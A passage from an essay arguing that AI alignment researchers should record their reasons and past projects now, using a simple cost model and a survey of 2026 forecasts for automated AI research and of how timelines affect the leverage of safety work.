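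Interviewing an expert is harder, since questions pitched at a beginner waste her time. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) tested a system that adjusts the depth of its questions to how much the person seems to know. It interviewed 246 people about language models and put 38 of the 45 who considered themselves experts in its top category. However, an interviewer could recognise an expert without finding out what she had forgotten to mention.

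*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports two studies in which people opened a link and answered by voice, without an appointment. This would suit a busy researcher, who could talk about one project on a train and another a week later. The paper leaves open whether these interviews are as rich or as faithful as ones conducted by people, and those qualities matter most for a record of reasons.

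Suppose better interviewers arrive in six months and halve the time that writing takes, so τ falls from 50 to 25. With α = e = 0 and S = 100, the best amount of writing stays at 35 hours, but the researcher captures 75% of the record's value in that time instead of 50%. She could lose about 36% of the record's value to forgetting while she waited and still do as well as if she had written it up now.

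That margin favors waiting, but it is large only because her record is barely worth writing. If S is 1,000, writing is so valuable that halving the time it takes adds little, and forgetting just 8.5% cancels the gain from waiting. Researchers with the most unrecorded knowledge therefore have the least reason to wait for better tools.

Most researchers can do some of the writing up now and the rest later. The first hours of writing are worth the most. In one hour, a researcher could spend three minutes on each of 20 dropped projects, noting when she stopped, what she believed then, who influenced her, and where the files are. An interviewer could later use these notes to jog her memory. Logging current work as she goes takes so little time that she has no reason to put it off.

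Waiting is also risky if the handover is near. Companies are likely to have the greatest need for people to test safeguards and review agents' work in the months before it, so a researcher who plans to write up her old projects just before automation may be leaving them for her busiest time.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

No forecast gives a date for automating alignment research, and forecasts for AI research as a whole use different definitions of automation. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, April 2026) counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra notes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

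Forecasts also moved a lot during 2026. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and gave a median date of late 2032 for more than 99% automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covered an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

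Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. The author warns that these guesses are not very stable.

On November 10, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the team member who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

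They get late 2027 by extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Their own model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimates. But in November, less than three months before this forecast, even the fastest version of the model gave the acceleration implied by those estimates a chance below 4%, so the model is not a very firm basis for that date.

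In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

The most detailed dissent came on November 22, when Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people have read too much into METR's report. Anthropic has probably given its researchers more computing power for experiments than past trends would suggest, which would explain part of the acceleration. He also doubts the speedups that researchers report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question,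 the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

He also objects that AI systems might become superhuman at AI research but still need a long time to collect data in other fields before they could outperform experts everywhere. If so, there could be a longer period in which automated researchers work alongside people and can use their records, even if that period starts in 2027.

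Recent forecasting errors give some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, measured from December 2026, the researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

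A full-time researcher has about 1,950 working hours until the end of 2027 and about 10,800 until late 2032. The model's figure of 76 hours for a near date is 4% of the shorter period, and its figure of 40 hours for a distant date is 0.4% of the longer one. Either amount fits easily into a year, so she can start without settling the disagreement about dates.

### Do short timelines deserve more weight?

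A researcher who thinks both dates are possible might still give more weight to the one that would make her work matter more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares the leverage of strategies if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means the impact a strategy would have if a particular timeline came true, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

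For work that prevents AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would lose in a takeover. On the note's two sets of estimates, that future is 29% and 54% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. On the second set, someone who could lower the risk of a takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have more leverage on the 2027 timeline if she could lower it by more than about 1.5 points there.

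Forethought considers this plausible for experienced researchers who can start at once, because on short timelines the field would have too few skilled people and no time to train more. Funders have more leverage around 2035, when they would have more ways to spend money well. These conclusions are tentative, and Forethought says it could easily have ranked the futures differently with a slightly different model or on another day.

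More leverage if the date is near makes both new research and records more important, so it isn't by itself a reason to write up. It only gives the near date more weight in the average. With α = 0.5 and e = 0, equal chances of the two dates gave 52 hours of writing. Counting everything as 1.5 times as important if the date is near raises that to 55.

The speed of the transition has a larger effect. Forethought expects that if automation comes in 2027, people will have little time to use AI workers of roughly human ability before much more capable systems replace them. A later date probably means a slower transition, with more time to direct such workers. These workers are the readers most likely to need a researcher's reasons, so a short period would make her record less valuable. If it halved S for the near date, the best amount of writing would fall from 76 hours to about 41, almost the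 same as for the distant date.

According to the note, the effective altruism community, which has supplied many AI safety researchers, also grows by 10% to 25% a year. If the alignment field grew at that pace from 2026 to 2035, her record would have 2.4 to 7.5 times as many potential readers. A clear explanation for newcomers would therefore be more valuable on a long timeline, while a short one favours a compact record that agents can use immediately. Newcomers and agents would both benefit from notes on why she chose her agenda, what she tried and what would change her mind.
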